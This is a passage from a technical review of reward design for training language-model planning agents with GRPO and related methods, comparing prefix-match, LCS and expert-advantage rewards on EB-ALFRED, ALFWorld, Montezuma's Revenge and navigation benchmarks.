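All of this assumes that the actions are independent, which is probably optimistic. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, tested this assumption by chaining school mathematics problems so that each needs the previous answer. Their model solved 82.8% of single problems. If errors were independent, it would have solved 68.5% of chains of two and 56.8% of chains of three, but it solved only 35.1% and 20.1%. They conclude that long chains require skills that practice on single problems doesn't teach, such as keeping track of intermediate results. An agent in a house must similarly remember where it has looked and what it has already done. When Motwani and colleagues trained only on chains of five, the model did not improve on long chains because it earned too little reward to learn from.

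### Groups that stop at the same action

In GRPO, the weak signal for late steps can vanish. Suppose the agent always performs the first four actions of the apple task correctly, then goes to the microwave with probability 0.02 and otherwise takes the cold apple to the table. Every rollout that skips the microwave has a linear prefix score of 0.4. The probability that all eight rollouts in a group skip it is $0.98^8$, or about 85%. Their scores are then equal, so the group provides no learning signal.

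In most of the other 15% of groups, one rollout goes to the microwave and seven don't, and GRPO strongly reinforces the one that does. At this probability, training is slow but not stuck, because the agent can learn the right step from about one group in seven. If the probability is 0.002, it can learn from only about one group in 63.

This problem grows as the agent gets better at the early actions. When the agent gets each action right with probability 0.7, its first mistake comes in many different places. Fewer than one group in 10,000 then has eight equal prefix scores, while about four in five have eight equal scores under the sparse reward. The prefix score therefore makes uniform groups rare at the start of training, but they can return later, when every rollout reaches the same difficult action and fails there.

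A designer may not notice that training has stalled, because loss and accuracy curves can look stable even when the updates have stopped having any effect, according to *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026). *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) tracked agents that operate phone apps and found that the share of rollout groups with equal or nearly equal rewards stayed substantial throughout training and tended to grow. In *Train Less, Learn More* (2026), the share of problems on which every rollout failed had a correlation of −0.86 with relative performance across training checkpoints. That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, since a weaker model will fail more problems anyway.

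*When Every Rollout Fails* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that uniform failure holds training back. The paper trained models on software repairs and research questions, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. On a fixed set of software tasks that the model initially failed, training with GRPO eventually led it to solve 8.1%. When a stronger model supplied short stretches of actions partway through failed attempts, and the trained model learned from those that led to success, the figure rose to 18.9%. This suggests that some of the failures came from a few difficult steps rather than from an inability to do the rest. However, more than four-fifths of the tasks stayed unsolved, so a lack of signal can't be the whole explanation.

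The training set-up can make stalls more or less likely. Wu and colleagues' filter keeps a group of eight plans only if at least one is perfect. If only one rollout gets past the difficult action, and it doesn't finish, the filter discards the only group that could have taught the agent to get past that action. Wu and colleagues also use prompts from later in the demonstration, which make this less likely. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps any group whose rewards vary by more than a threshold, even if none of its answers is perfect.

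Liu and colleagues' reward is 80% LCS and 20% format. If all the plans in a group have the same LCS score, only the format score can vary, and GRPO reinforces tiny differences in it as strongly as large ones. This probably mattered little in their case, because the format reward was near its maximum within about 20 training steps.

### When the agent stops exploring

An agent can only learn to go to the microwave if it sometimes goes there. Training tends to make this rarer, because reinforcing one action takes probability away from the others and makes the policy more predictable. *RC-GRPO* (2026) proves that a sufficiently peaked policy, one that puts nearly all its probability on one course of action, produces a group of identical rollouts and therefore no learning signal. Sampling more rollouts from such a policy helps little, because most of them repeat the same failure.

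The agent can end up repeating itself. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of how training assigns credit to individual actions, describes an "echo trap" that an earlier project, RAGEN, reported, in which agents with a sparse reward settled into safe, repetitive behaviour. The survey treats this as one observed failure rather than a general law.

A common explanation is that some successful rollouts contain useless repetitions, and GRPO rewards every action in a successful rollout. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL*, argue that this can't be the main cause, because the same repetitions occur more often in failures. If the agent takes a bad action with probability q, and the action lowers its chance of success by r, then the average push on that action is

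$$-\,q(1-q)\,r$$

if we ignore the division by the standard deviation. This is always negative, so GRPO should discourage the action. But the push is strongest at q = 0.5 and fades as the action becomes a habit. Suppose that reopening an open fridge costs the agent ten percentage points of success. At q = 0.5 the push is −0.025, and at q = 0.95 it is −0.005, because nearly all the rollouts the agent could compare contain the same mistake.

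Liu, Wu and colleagues think agents repeat themselves more as training goes on because the steps are so similar. In ALFWorld, one prompt differs from the next by only a line or two, and the same few commands recur. When they trained a model on a single prompt and action, the probability of actions after other prompts changed noticeably, especially that of the same action. Rewarding "open fridge" where it is useful can therefore also make it more likely where it is useless. They also sampled ten actions at each point where the agent had repeated itself, and the share of points where at least five of the ten were repeats grew during training. They recommend starting from a model that rarely makes such mistakes, for example one that has had supervised fine-tuning.

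Their agents trained on task success, so training on a match score might give different results. Under a strict prefix score, a needless second "open fridge" ends the match, which makes r large. The repetition doesn't lower LCS/k unless it uses up steps the agent needs later.

### After a wrong action

Strict prefix matching also ignores everything after the first action that differs from the expert's, however confident the agent is. GRPO still updates those later actions, but their advantage reflects only how the rollout began. Actions that recover well from an early mistake get a negative advantage if the other rollouts matched for longer, while aimless actions after a long match get a positive one. Over many rollouts these effects should average out, so the updates add noise without teaching the agent how to finish the task.

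An agent that matches the expert's action with probability 0.7 at each step matches all of the first nine actions in only 4% of rollouts. The other 96% contain no information about the tenth action. A group of eight rollouts has only a 28% chance of including at least one that matches the first nine.

LCS avoids this, and in Liu and colleagues' comparison, agents trained with it completed more long tasks than those trained with the prefix score (see "Results in household planning and navigation"). But the extra credit can reward the wrong behavior. An agent that skips the microwave and puts the cold apple on the table matches six of the expert's ten actions, while one that goes to the microwave and then gets stuck matches five. If a group contains only these two kinds of rollout, training with LCS makes the agent more likely to skip the heating.

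Deng and colleagues avoid this problem by having the model predict one step at a time. They split an expert solution of N steps into N − 1 prompts, each containing the expert's work so far, and reward the model according to how closely its next step resembles the expert's. A mistake at step three therefore doesn't affect the reward for step four. They tested this on mathematics and software tasks. An agent trained this way still gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes, because the earlier steps in every prompt are the expert's. Other methods let the agent finish the task itself from a later step, or change the discount factor during training (see "Training methods that carry agents to the end of the task").

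### A theorem about partial matches

In *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023) use a theorem and a controlled experiment to explain why rewarding partial matches may slow learning. Their agents follow written instructions and are rewarded for behaviour that matches the current sentence. Huang et al. assume that a completed task always earns more than a partial match, so finishing remains the best policy.

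The theorem concerns actor-critic methods, in which one network, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates the return. It divides policies into three groups. Policies in group G reach the goal and earn $R_G$ on average. Those in group L match the instructions partly, never reach the goal and earn $R_L$. The rest earn nothing. If $P_G$ and $P_L$ are the probabilities that the current policy belongs to G or L, the critic's estimate approaches

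$$Q = P_L R_L + P_G R_G$$

The actor's update is this estimate times the gradient of the policy, $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$. Writing c for $P_L + P_G$, Huang and colleagues rearrange the update as

$$c\,R_L\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s) \;+\; (R_G - R_L)\,P_G\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

They interpret the second term as movement towards policies that reach the goal, and the first as a deviation. A larger reward for partial matches strengthens the first term and weakens the second, so they conclude that it slows learning.

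The proof assumes that the environment and the policies are deterministic, the initial policy is chosen uniformly at random from all policies, the critic starts at zero, and the network can represent a good policy. It also assumes that the sizes of groups G and L are fixed, and it treats c as a constant.

The idea behind the theorem is reasonable, but the algebra doesn't establish it. Both terms multiply the same gradient, so they point in the same direction, and the formula doesn't distinguish progress from deviation. Raising $R_L$ makes the total update larger. The critic's estimate is also a single average over all policies, whereas a useful critic gives different values to different states and actions. If $P_G$ is close to zero, the update under a sparse reward is also close to zero, which is why designers add partial rewards. The theorem is better understood as describing how false credit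 could mislead an agent, and the experiment has to show whether it does.

### The test in Montezuma's Revenge

The experiment used three rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with very sparse rewards. In room A2 the agent has to climb down a ladder, cross a conveyor belt, swing from a rope, jump over a skull, fetch a key and return to a door near the start. Huang and colleagues took the instructions from game forums.

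Huang and colleagues trained their agents with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update. Most agents also received a curiosity bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens. To separate the effect of partial credit from errors in a learned reward, the researchers wrote three exact matching rules. The first gave a reward of 1 for each sentence the agent carried out in full and in order. The second also gave 0.5 for a partial match, such as the right action in the wrong place, but still required the right order. The third gave full and partial credit in any order. The researchers also trained a classifier to judge matches, using 5,000 short clips of human play.

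Learning speed here is an area-under-the-curve score based on wins per episode during training, and higher is better. Each room had ten runs.

| Reward added to curiosity-driven PPO | Success rate | Speed, all rooms | Room A1 | Room A2 | Room B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.550 | 0.201 | 0.633 | 0.817 |
| Full matches in order | 100% | 0.608 | 0.433 | 0.571 | 0.821 |
| Partial matches in order | 73.3% | 0.183 | 0.225 | 0.165 | 0.161 |
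| Partial matches in any order | 16.7% | 0.051 | 0.152 | all failed | all failed |
| Trained classifier | 16.7% | 0.069 | 0.174 | all failed | 0.033 |

Partial credit seriously hindered learning in two of the three rooms. In B3, all ten agents given partial credit for following the instructions in order eventually succeeded, but at a fifth of the speed of agents using curiosity alone. In A2, agents that could earn credit in any order kept walking left to the door to get the reward for the last instruction. They didn't have the key, so they couldn't open the door and stayed stuck near the start.

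Results were more mixed in Room A1, which was easier. Only half the agents with partial credit in order succeeded, yet the average speed across all ten was slightly above that of curiosity alone. If the five failures scored zero, the five successes averaged 0.45, more than twice as fast as agents with no added reward. Partial credit seems to have led to quick success in some runs and none in others.

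Full-match rewards also helped an agent that had no curiosity bonus. Plain PPO failed in every room, but PPO with full-match rewards succeeded in all its runs in A2, the only room where Huang and colleagues report this combination. Its speed there was 0.287. Curiosity alone did much better, at 0.633, and adding full-match rewards to it reduced the speed to 0.571. Huang and colleagues point to a shortcut that the instructions omitted. The curious agent learned to jump off a ledge, but the instructions told it to climb down the ladder, so rewarding it for following them encouraged the longer route.

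Leaving some intermediate steps out of the instructions did not significantly slow learning, but removing all information about actions and keeping only the places to reach made it slower and less predictable.

Of the three rules, the first is the closest to a progress index, and it never prevented an agent from finishing. The harm came from rewarding agents for steps they hadn't completed. The 73.3% and 16.7% results therefore apply less to prefix scores than to LCS, video similarity and learned judges of progress.

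### A newer test with learned rewards

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), by the same group, extended the work to vision-language models, which score how well an agent's behaviour fits an instruction. The tests covered Montezuma's Revenge, a survival game called Crafter, and a grid world in which the agent follows a sequence of instructions. In all three, agents trained with rewards from these models did worse than agents trained with a curiosity bonus. In the grid world, agents scored 55.5 with curiosity alone, against 12.4 and 19.4 with two versions of the learned reward. The models gave high scores to attempts that completed only half of a two-part instruction or did both halves in the wrong order.

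A second experiment compared the effects of missing and false rewards. One set of agents received correct subgoal rewards, but with some missing. Another received every correct reward, plus small one-off rewards of 0.1 at irrelevant places on the map. The false rewards did more harm than the missing ones. The comparison isn't exact, because removing a given percentage of subgoals isn't the same amount of error as adding rewards to that percentage of the map.

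The proposed remedy is to give a single reward of 1 when the match score passes a high threshold, and to reduce rewards that occur too often. Adding this to curiosity raised the Montezuma score from 0.174 to 0.267 or 0.279, depending on the model. The combination scored only slightly higher than curiosity alone in the grid world, and well below it in Crafter. According to the paper, some credit for partial success may still help exploration, provided the reward doesn't overstate its value.

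### Where agents stop

No published study appears to examine where along a demonstration agents stop when they train on a prefix score or another match score. Based on the signal calculation, failures should cluster at the first difficult action, but nobody seems to have checked this by recording n throughout training.

The closest evidence comes from agents with other rewards. Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents*, used an automated analysis to classify failures on 812 web tasks. Across several kinds of model, between 42% and 49% of failures involved getting stuck midway in an unproductive loop, though "midway" describes a type of behaviour, not a measured point in the task. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) measured where errors occurred in agents that search for information and write answers. In failed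 attempts, the first errors were concentrated at the very beginning and the very end, a pattern that early stalls alone don't explain.

In ALFWorld, failed agents mostly wander. *ARLArena* (2026) found that they often spend a long time moving from place to place and handle few objects, while successful agents move on to opening, taking and using things. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) shows failed GRPO agents spending all 50 steps on commands that had no effect and on returning to places they had already visited. GRPO agents solved 58.8% of one set of evaluation games within 30 steps and 66.3% within 50. The last 20 steps added only 7.5 percentage points, so the extra time did not help most of the agents still working at step 30.

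*Resolving State-Representation Mismatch* (2026) provides a measure that a direct study could use. It scores a plan by its longest optimal prefix, the share of actions before the first one that fails to bring the agent a step closer to the goal. Unlike matching against one demonstration, this accepts any equally short solution. The measure would need adjusting for household tasks, because an expert's habits aren't always efficient. For example, the shortest way to deliver a hot apple takes eight actions and leaves both doors open, so the optimal prefix of the ten-action demonstration would end just before "close fridge", giving it a score of 3/8.

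## Results in household planning and navigation

Two groups have trained household planners on match scores and then counted how many tasks the planners complete in a simulator. Both found that planners complete more tasks after this training, but one group recommends the quadratic prefix score and the other the longest common subsequence (LCS).

Both studies tested agents on EB-ALFRED, which has 300 tasks in six groups. The Base group has plain instructions, such as putting washed lettuce in the refrigerator. Four other groups use harder wording, for example by describing an object's colour or position instead of naming it. Tasks in the long-horizon group often take more than 15 actions, such as slicing an apple, putting the knife in a bowl, heating a slice and putting it on the table. Nearly all the published group scores are multiples of 2%, as they would be with 50 tasks in each group.

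### ORBIT

Wu and colleagues call their method ORBIT. They started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that takes images and text as input, and fine-tuned it on 8,839 examples from a stronger model's successful plans. They then applied GRPO with the quadratic prefix score to 43,898 prompts taken from ALFRED demonstrations, with one prompt per expert action. They didn't run the simulator during this stage.

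Those numbers imply short demonstrations. ALFRED has 8,055 of them, so the average is between five and seven actions, depending on whether Wu and colleagues used all of ALFRED or only its training portion. These are coarse actions such as "Pickup handtowel", not ALFRED's small movements. The prompts start at every point in a demonstration, so a typical prompt leaves about four actions to predict. If the agent has a 0.7 chance of getting each action right, the quadratic score gives the first action 24 times as strong a learning signal as the last when there are ten actions, but less than 4 times as strong when there are four. ORBIT's training therefore has a much milder form of the imbalance that can stall an agent on the early steps.

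Wu and colleagues compared several orders of training. The percentages are success rates averaged over five of the six groups, excluding the long-horizon tasks. EB-Habitat, which was not used in training, has different rooms, objects and actions.

| Training | EB-ALFRED | EB-Habitat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 14.0% |
| Prefix reward only | 14.4% | 17.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) only | 57.3% | 13.6% |
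| Prefix reward, then SFT | 59.2% | 11.4% |
| SFT, then more SFT on the ALFRED demonstrations | 66.8% | 11.6% |
| SFT, then prefix reward | 72.4% | 22.4% |

The prefix reward added 15.1 percentage points to the score after SFT. More SFT on the same demonstrations added 9.5 points, so well over half of the gain was available without any reward. The remaining 5.6 points amount to 14 of 250 tasks. If the two tests had used separate samples of tasks, the 95% interval for this difference would be about −2 to +14 points, so it could easily be due to chance. They used the same tasks, which probably narrows the interval, but by an unknown amount.

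The choice of random seed seems to matter less. Wu and colleagues repeated the training with five seeds, and the average success rate stayed between 71.8% and 73.6%. They don't report repeated runs for the model with extra SFT.

Training with the prefix reward alone worked poorly, probably because the untrained model wrote too few good plans for GRPO to reinforce.

The supervised stage also makes the absolute scores hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues collected its training examples from a subset of EB-ALFRED's tasks, so the planner may have done well partly because it had been trained on some of the test tasks. This affects all the rows that include SFT, but this shouldn't much affect the comparison between those rows.

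### How much of the gain comes from matching a sequence

Wu and colleagues also trained versions of the model that predict only the next action, then observe the environment again before predicting another. With only one action to predict, a prefix score measures whether the model chose the expert's next action.

| Actions predicted at a time | SFT only | SFT, then reward |
|---|---|---|
| One | 49.6% | 69.7% |
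| All remaining actions | 57.3% | 72.4% |

The one-action version gained 20 points from reinforcement learning, more than the full-plan version did, and ended less than three points behind it. Wu and colleagues present this as evidence that predicting several actions at once doesn't explain ORBIT's success. The result also suggests that most of the benefit comes from rewarding the expert's choice in each situation, and rewarding an unbroken run of those choices adds little, at least on tasks of ordinary length.

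For the full-plan version, Wu and colleagues compared several rewards. The quadratic prefix score did better than the linear one and two scores that compare numerical representations of the plans' text. Rewarding only the output format brought no meaningful gain, but dropping the format reward made the planner worse. The researchers did not test LCS or train the same model on actual task success. They list ERA, a planner of the same size that learned from rewards in the simulator, at 67.2%. But ERA had different training data, so its lower score can't be attributed to the reward. ORBIT more clearly saved training time, taking 8 to 10 hours compared with 36 to 40 for reinforcement learning in the simulator.

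The tests with imperfect demonstrations look less reassuring next to a test with fewer demonstrations:

| Demonstrations used for the prefix reward | EB-ALFRED |
|---|---|
| All, unaltered | 72.4% |
| All, 10% altered | 69.6% |
| All, 20% altered | 64.0% |
| Half, unaltered | 68.4% |
| One fifth, unaltered | 65.2% |

Adding pointless actions or detours to 20% of the demonstrations lowered performance about as much as discarding 80% of them. This makes sense for a prefix score, because a sensible plan that omits a pointless early action in the expert sequence gets no credit for the steps that follow. The alterations lowered performance by 4 points on Base tasks and by 12 points on tasks that depend on spatial descriptions.

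### The earlier version, and the missing long tasks

ORBIT grew out of REBP, a planner that Wu, Fan and colleagues (2025) described a year earlier in *Reinforced Reasoning for Embodied Planning*. The two papers share six authors, a code repository, the 43,898 prompts and the quadratic score. *Reinforced Reasoning for Interactive Multi-step Embodied Planning*, a conference paper with a nearly identical abstract, appears to be a version in between. REBP and ORBIT are therefore best treated as two stages of one project, not as independent evidence that the prefix score works.

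REBP's reward had one rule that the ORBIT paper doesn't mention. The rule subtracted 0.25 from the reward if only one expert action remained and the model wrote a longer plan. This discouraged the model from padding its plan when it should simply finish.

REBP completed 21% of EB-ALFRED tasks after supervised fine-tuning and 35.6% after training with the prefix reward, a gain of 14.6 points. ORBIT's gain was almost the same, although REBP's figures cover all six task groups. The two versions differ most in the supervised stage, where REBP had a little over 4,000 examples and ORBIT had more than twice as many, all from successful attempts.

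The EB-Habitat results need some caution because REBP and ORBIT have identical scores on the five groups that both papers report (56%, 8%, 18%, 16% and 14%). The Base scores for the other training orders that appear in both papers are also identical. This is unlikely to be chance, since the two models scored 54% and 86% on EB-ALFRED's Base tasks. The later paper probably reuses the earlier model's results. If so, the prefix reward did help REBP in an unfamiliar simulator, where its average rose from 12.3% to 20%, but ORBIT's own performance there is unknown.

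REBP completed 3 of the 50 long-horizon tasks (6%). ORBIT's main table leaves this group out. In an appendix, Wu and colleagues cite lack of space and add that long tasks remain challenging for their method. The omission is especially important because an agent trained on a prefix score should have the most trouble finishing long tasks. It also affects ORBIT's ranking. If ORBIT completed 6% of the long tasks, as REBP did, its average over all six groups would be 61.3% instead of 72.4%.

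### RoboGPT-R1 and the choice of match score

Liu and colleagues did report results on the long tasks, and they ran the most direct comparison of match scores so far. Their planner, RoboGPT-R1, uses a smaller, three-billion-parameter model. They fine-tuned it on a cleaned version of REBP's supervised data, then applied GRPO mainly on REBP's ALFRED prompts. For the comparison, they changed only the match score and kept the model, data, format reward and amount of training the same.

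| Match score used in training | Average, six groups | Long-horizon tasks completed | 95% interval for long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 42.0% | 13 of 50 (26%) | 16–40% |
| Position by position | 43.7% | 10 of 50 (20%) | 11–33% |
| Quadratic prefix | 48.3% | 17 of 50 (34%) | 22–48% |
| LCS | 55.3% | 25 of 50 (50%) | 37–63% |

(The intervals are calculated from the number of tasks and leave out variation between training runs.)

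LCS clearly improved on the starting model, by 13.3 points overall. Its advantage over the prefix score is less certain. The gap is 16 points (8 tasks) on long tasks, with a 95% interval from about −3 to +35, and 7 points over all 300 tasks, with an interval from about −1 to +15. These intervals treat the two tests as separate samples, but both planners attempted the same tasks, so the evidence is somewhat stronger than the intervals suggest. However, Liu and colleagues give only one result per reward, and a second training run could change the gap.

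The model trained with the position-by-position score completed three fewer long tasks than the starting model. That difference is too small to conclude that the score does harm, but a long task gives the agent more chances to take an extra action, and one extra action is enough to ruin this score.

The results across task groups fit the argument for LCS. LCS and the prefix score tied at 62% on Base tasks, which have short plans and plain instructions. LCS had its largest leads over the prefix score on long tasks (16 points) and tasks with spatial descriptions (12 points). A planner given a difficult description may go to the wrong place first and then correct itself, and LCS gives credit for the correction.

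The comparison may also favour scores that lead to faster learning. Training lasted 80 steps of 512 prompts each, slightly less than one pass through the data. A planner trained with the prefix score might have caught up later, but Liu and colleagues don't report longer runs.

### A match score of 0.8 and a success rate of 55%

During RoboGPT-R1's training, the average LCS score rose from about 0.30 to about 0.80, while success on EB-ALFRED rose only from 42% to 55.3%.

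One reason a high score may not mean the agent finished the task is that the score gives partial credit. An average of 0.8 could mean that four plans in five match the expert completely and the rest not at all, or that every plan contains only four of the expert's five actions. A plan can also fail despite matching the expert completely, or succeed despite matching poorly.

The two numbers also come from different problems. Many training prompts start late in an expert's demonstration, so some require only one or two more actions. In the test, the planner starts from the beginning, and its mistakes affect the steps that follow. The ALFRED prompts also differ from EB-ALFRED in their actions, task types and length. Some of the rise from 0.30 probably came from learning how ALFRED's demonstrations are written, which raises the match score without making the planner better at household tasks.

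RoboGPT-R1's success rate did go up, so these results don't show that it learned to exploit its reward. But a designer who watched only the training curve would have greatly overestimated the improvement. Testing the model periodically in the simulator would avoid this, and it takes far less computation than using the simulator for every rollout.

### Reconciling the two sets of results

The papers report different results for the prefix score. ORBIT reached 72.4% with it, whereas in Liu and colleagues' experiments RoboGPT-R1 reached 48.3%, less than with LCS. Part of the difference comes from the long-horizon group, without which RoboGPT-R1 averages 51.2% with the prefix score and 56.4% with LCS. The rest probably comes from the starting point and the training set-up. ORBIT had more than twice as many parameters, a score of 57.3% before reinforcement learning (against 45.2% for RoboGPT-R1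 on the same five groups), and eight rollouts per prompt instead of five.

Both teams found that the prefix score helps. On the five shared groups, it added 15.1 points for ORBIT and 6.0 for the smaller model. Wu and colleagues didn't test LCS, so their results don't contradict the claim that it is better. ORBIT might have done even better with LCS, or its advantage might shrink in a stronger model that makes fewer early mistakes.

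Liu and colleagues emphasise a much larger contrast, between RoboGPT-R1's 50% on long tasks and REBP's 6%, but these two systems differ in more than their rewards. Liu and colleagues' planner already completed 26% of long tasks before any reinforcement learning, and training it on REBP's prefix score raised this to 34%. Judging by the controlled test, the choice of score accounts for perhaps 16 of the 44 points, so the prefix score can't be the main reason for REBP's weakness on long tasks.

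Data preparation affected the results at least as much as the reward did. Liu and colleagues removed truncated answers, put the parts of each answer in a consistent order so that the planner describes the scene before it reasons, took long examples out of the prompts, and added about a thousand examples of other tasks. With these changes, a three-billion-parameter model scored 42% after SFT, twice what REBP's larger model scored at the same stage. LCS training on the supervised examples alone reached only 44.3%. Adding the ALFRED prompts added 11 points, while using LCS instead of the prefix score added 7.

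The two groups do seem to disagree about whether SFT can make use of the ALFRED demonstrations. ORBIT's model gained 9.5 points from more SFT on them. Liu and colleagues' model completed only 6% of tasks when they used the ALFRED-based set for SFT from the start, and they concluded that only reinforcement learning could make use of this data. The order of training may explain the difference. ORBIT's model had already learned EB-ALFRED's actions and format before it saw the ALFRED demonstrations, an order Liu and colleagues didn't try. Their result supports only the narrower claim that the ALFRED-based set is a bad place to start SFT.

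### Rewarding the expert's next choice

Xu, Zheng and Mu (2026), in *RoboAgent*, tested a reward for copying single decisions in a planner that uses one three-billion-parameter model for several jobs. As a scheduler, the model chooses the next request, such as finding where to search or checking whether an object is in view. It then answers that request or turns it into actions. Xu and colleagues first trained the model on expert plans, then on corrected versions of its own attempts. Finally, they trained the scheduler by reinforcement learning on stored situations, without running the simulator.

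They compared two ways to reward the scheduler in this last stage. One gives 1 if the scheduler's output matches the expert's and 0 otherwise. The other uses the expert's advantage, which measures how much worse off an expert would be if it had to take over after the scheduler's choice:

$$A(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

R is 1 if the choice completes a part of the task that involves handling an object, and V(s) is the total discounted reward an expert would collect from state s onward.

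| Final training stage | ALFWorld, with images | EB-ALFRED |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 64.3% |
| Reward for matching the expert | 69.4% | 65.0% |
| Expert's advantage | 77.6% | 67.0% |

The matching reward seems useless here, and perhaps harmful, but the differences are small. The ALFWorld percentages are consistent with a test of 134 games, of which the three planners won 98, 93 and 104. On EB-ALFRED, the planner trained with the matching reward completed two more tasks than the one trained without reinforcement learning, and the planner trained with the expert's advantage completed eight more. Xu and colleagues say the result arises because the matching reward does not account for an action's long-term consequences.

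That explanation is hard to square with the way they calculated the advantage. With no simulator to supply the next state, they assumed that an output matching the expert's leads where the expert would have gone, and that any other output earns nothing and leaves the remaining work unchanged. A match then has an advantage of exactly 0, because V(s) already counts what the expert would earn. For a mismatch, V(s′) equals V(s), so the advantage is

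$$\gamma V(s) - V(s) = -(1-\gamma)\,V(s)$$

Every mismatch in a given situation gets the same penalty, just as every mismatch gets 0 under the matching reward. The two methods therefore rank the scheduler's possible outputs identically and differ only in how much weight they give each situation. If every remaining step earns 1 and γ = 0.9, the penalty for a mismatch is 0.27 with three steps left and 0.10 with one left, so the advantage puts more weight on decisions early in the task. This might be enough to explain the better scores, since an early mistake can spoil everything that follows, but chance might also explain them.

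The advantage is more informative when the simulator is running, because the planner can then earn credit for completing part of the task in its own way. In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues trained a small language model to play the text version of ALFWorld. GRPO with a reward for winning reached 72.8%, while training with the expert's advantage reached 94.8%, averaged over three runs. The advantage formula has the same form as potential-based shaping, with V as the potential, and V depends on which parts of the task remain. The experiment therefore supports rewarding measured progress, not copying the expert's wording or exact actions.

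### Long tasks without sequence matching

RoboAgent completed 80% of EB-ALFRED's long tasks, more than any planner trained on a match score. Xu and colleagues also list WAP, a seven-billion-parameter planner trained only by supervised learning on augmented data, at 70%. Claude-3.5-Sonnet, a general-purpose model from 2024 with no special training for these tasks, also completed 70%.

| Planner | Main training after the base model | Five groups | Long-horizon | All six |
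|---|---|---|---|---|
| REBP, 7B | SFT, then prefix reward | 41.6% | 6% | 35.6% |
| ORBIT, 7B | SFT, then prefix reward | 72.4% | not reported | not reported |
| RoboGPT-R1, 3B | SFT, then LCS reward | 56.4% | 50% | 55.3% |
| WAP, 7B | SFT only | 61.2% | 70% | 62.7% |
| RoboAgent, 3B | SFT, corrected attempts, expert's advantage | 64.4% | 80% | 67.0% |

ORBIT has the best score on the five groups. It would have to complete 40% of the long tasks to equal RoboAgent's average over all six. The planners' training data also differed. Xu and colleagues used only ALFRED's training tasks and excluded EB-ALFRED's test tasks, whereas the supervised data for REBP, ORBIT and RoboGPT-R1 came from EB-ALFRED.

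With suitable data, WAP completed 35 of the 50 long tasks using SFT alone, which suggests that long tasks may not need a special reward. RoboGPT-R1's rise from 26% to 50% is still a real improvement for that model, but a better supervised stage might have achieved the same. Most of RoboAgent's success also came before reinforcement learning. It completed 62% of all EB-ALFRED tasks after training on expert plans alone, and the later stages added 5 percentage points.

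*EmbodiedBrain* (ZTE NebulaBrain Team, 2025) took another approach to long plans by giving the model some of the earlier steps as hints during reinforcement learning. The system also combines new data, several reward functions and a learned judge, so its overall results can't show what any one reward contributed.

Xu and colleagues manually reviewed RoboAgent's failures on EB-ALFRED. In about half, the planner failed to find or recognise the right object. In 18%, it misinterpreted the instruction. Another 17% came from low-level control, such as standing next to an object that it couldn't pick up in the simulator, and 9% came from ambiguous instructions. Only 3% came from skipping a necessary step, such as opening a cabinet before putting something in it. So by this stage of training, the planner was mostly choosing the right steps in the right order. A better score for action order would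 therefore do little for this planner, though other planners may fail differently.

### Following a route

In household tasks, the expert's sequence is usually one of several ways to get the result, but in navigation the route can be part of the instruction. A robot told to go through the kitchen and past the sofa has not done what it was told if it reaches the right spot through the hallway.

Early benchmarks for following written directions through buildings mostly checked whether the agent stopped near the goal. In 2019, Vihan Jain and colleagues built a harder test by joining pairs of existing routes, so that the direct way to the goal often skipped much of the described path. They also introduced a score measuring how much of that path the agent covers, reduced if the agent's path is too long or too short. When they added this score to the reward, agents' scores in unfamiliar buildings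 rose from about 20% to 35%, but the share of agents that reached the goal fell slightly, from about 29% to 26%.

Jain and colleagues' score takes little account of the order in which the agent visits places. Later that year, Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues proposed one based on dynamic time warping, which does:

$$\mathrm{nDTW} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\mathrm{DTW}(R,Q)}{|R|\,d}\Big)$$

DTW(R, Q) is the total distance between the described route R and the agent's path Q after their points are matched in order as closely as possible. |R| is the number of points on the route, and d is the distance within which an agent counts as having arrived, usually three metres. Suppose a straight route has six points, two metres apart. An agent that follows it to the end scores 1. An agent that stops at the third point is 2, 4 and 6 metres from the remaining three, so its total distance is 12 and its score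 is $e^{-12/18}$, or 0.51. An agent therefore gets about half the reward for following half the route, and the most for finishing it. Ilharco and colleagues reported that agents trained on this score did better on both the original and the joined routes.

VLN-R1, a navigation system that Zhangyang Qi and colleagues presented in 2025, applies this kind of reward to current vision-language models. After supervised fine-tuning, the system is trained using GRPO with a reward that compares several predicted actions with the expert's and gives the earliest actions the most weight. ORBIT's quadratic score instead gives later actions more weight. Emphasizing the earliest actions makes sense for an agent that will soon look around and plan again, but it rewards the agent less for planning all the way to the goal.

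## Results in text-based environments

The program that runs a text game often has a complete solution to it, and some can work out a new solution when the player goes wrong. A designer can then reward progress without requiring one fixed list of actions. Researchers have also trained many text agents with rewards only for winning, which provides a baseline for agents rewarded for matching an expert's actions.

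### TextWorld's winning list

TextWorld, the engine behind ALFWorld, generates its own games and makes sure that a player can win each one. By default it gives a reward only for winning, but Côté and colleagues built in an optional intermediate reward. The engine keeps a list of commands that would win the game from the current state, and it updates the list after every command:

- If the agent gives the next command on the list, the engine removes it. The list gets shorter and the agent gets a positive reward.
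- If the agent moves away from the solution, the engine adds commands that undo the mistake. The list gets longer and the agent gets a negative reward.
- If the command makes no difference to the quest, the list stays the same and the reward is 0.

Ammanabrolu and Riedl (2019), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Knowledge Graphs*, give the sizes of these rewards as +1, −1 and 0.

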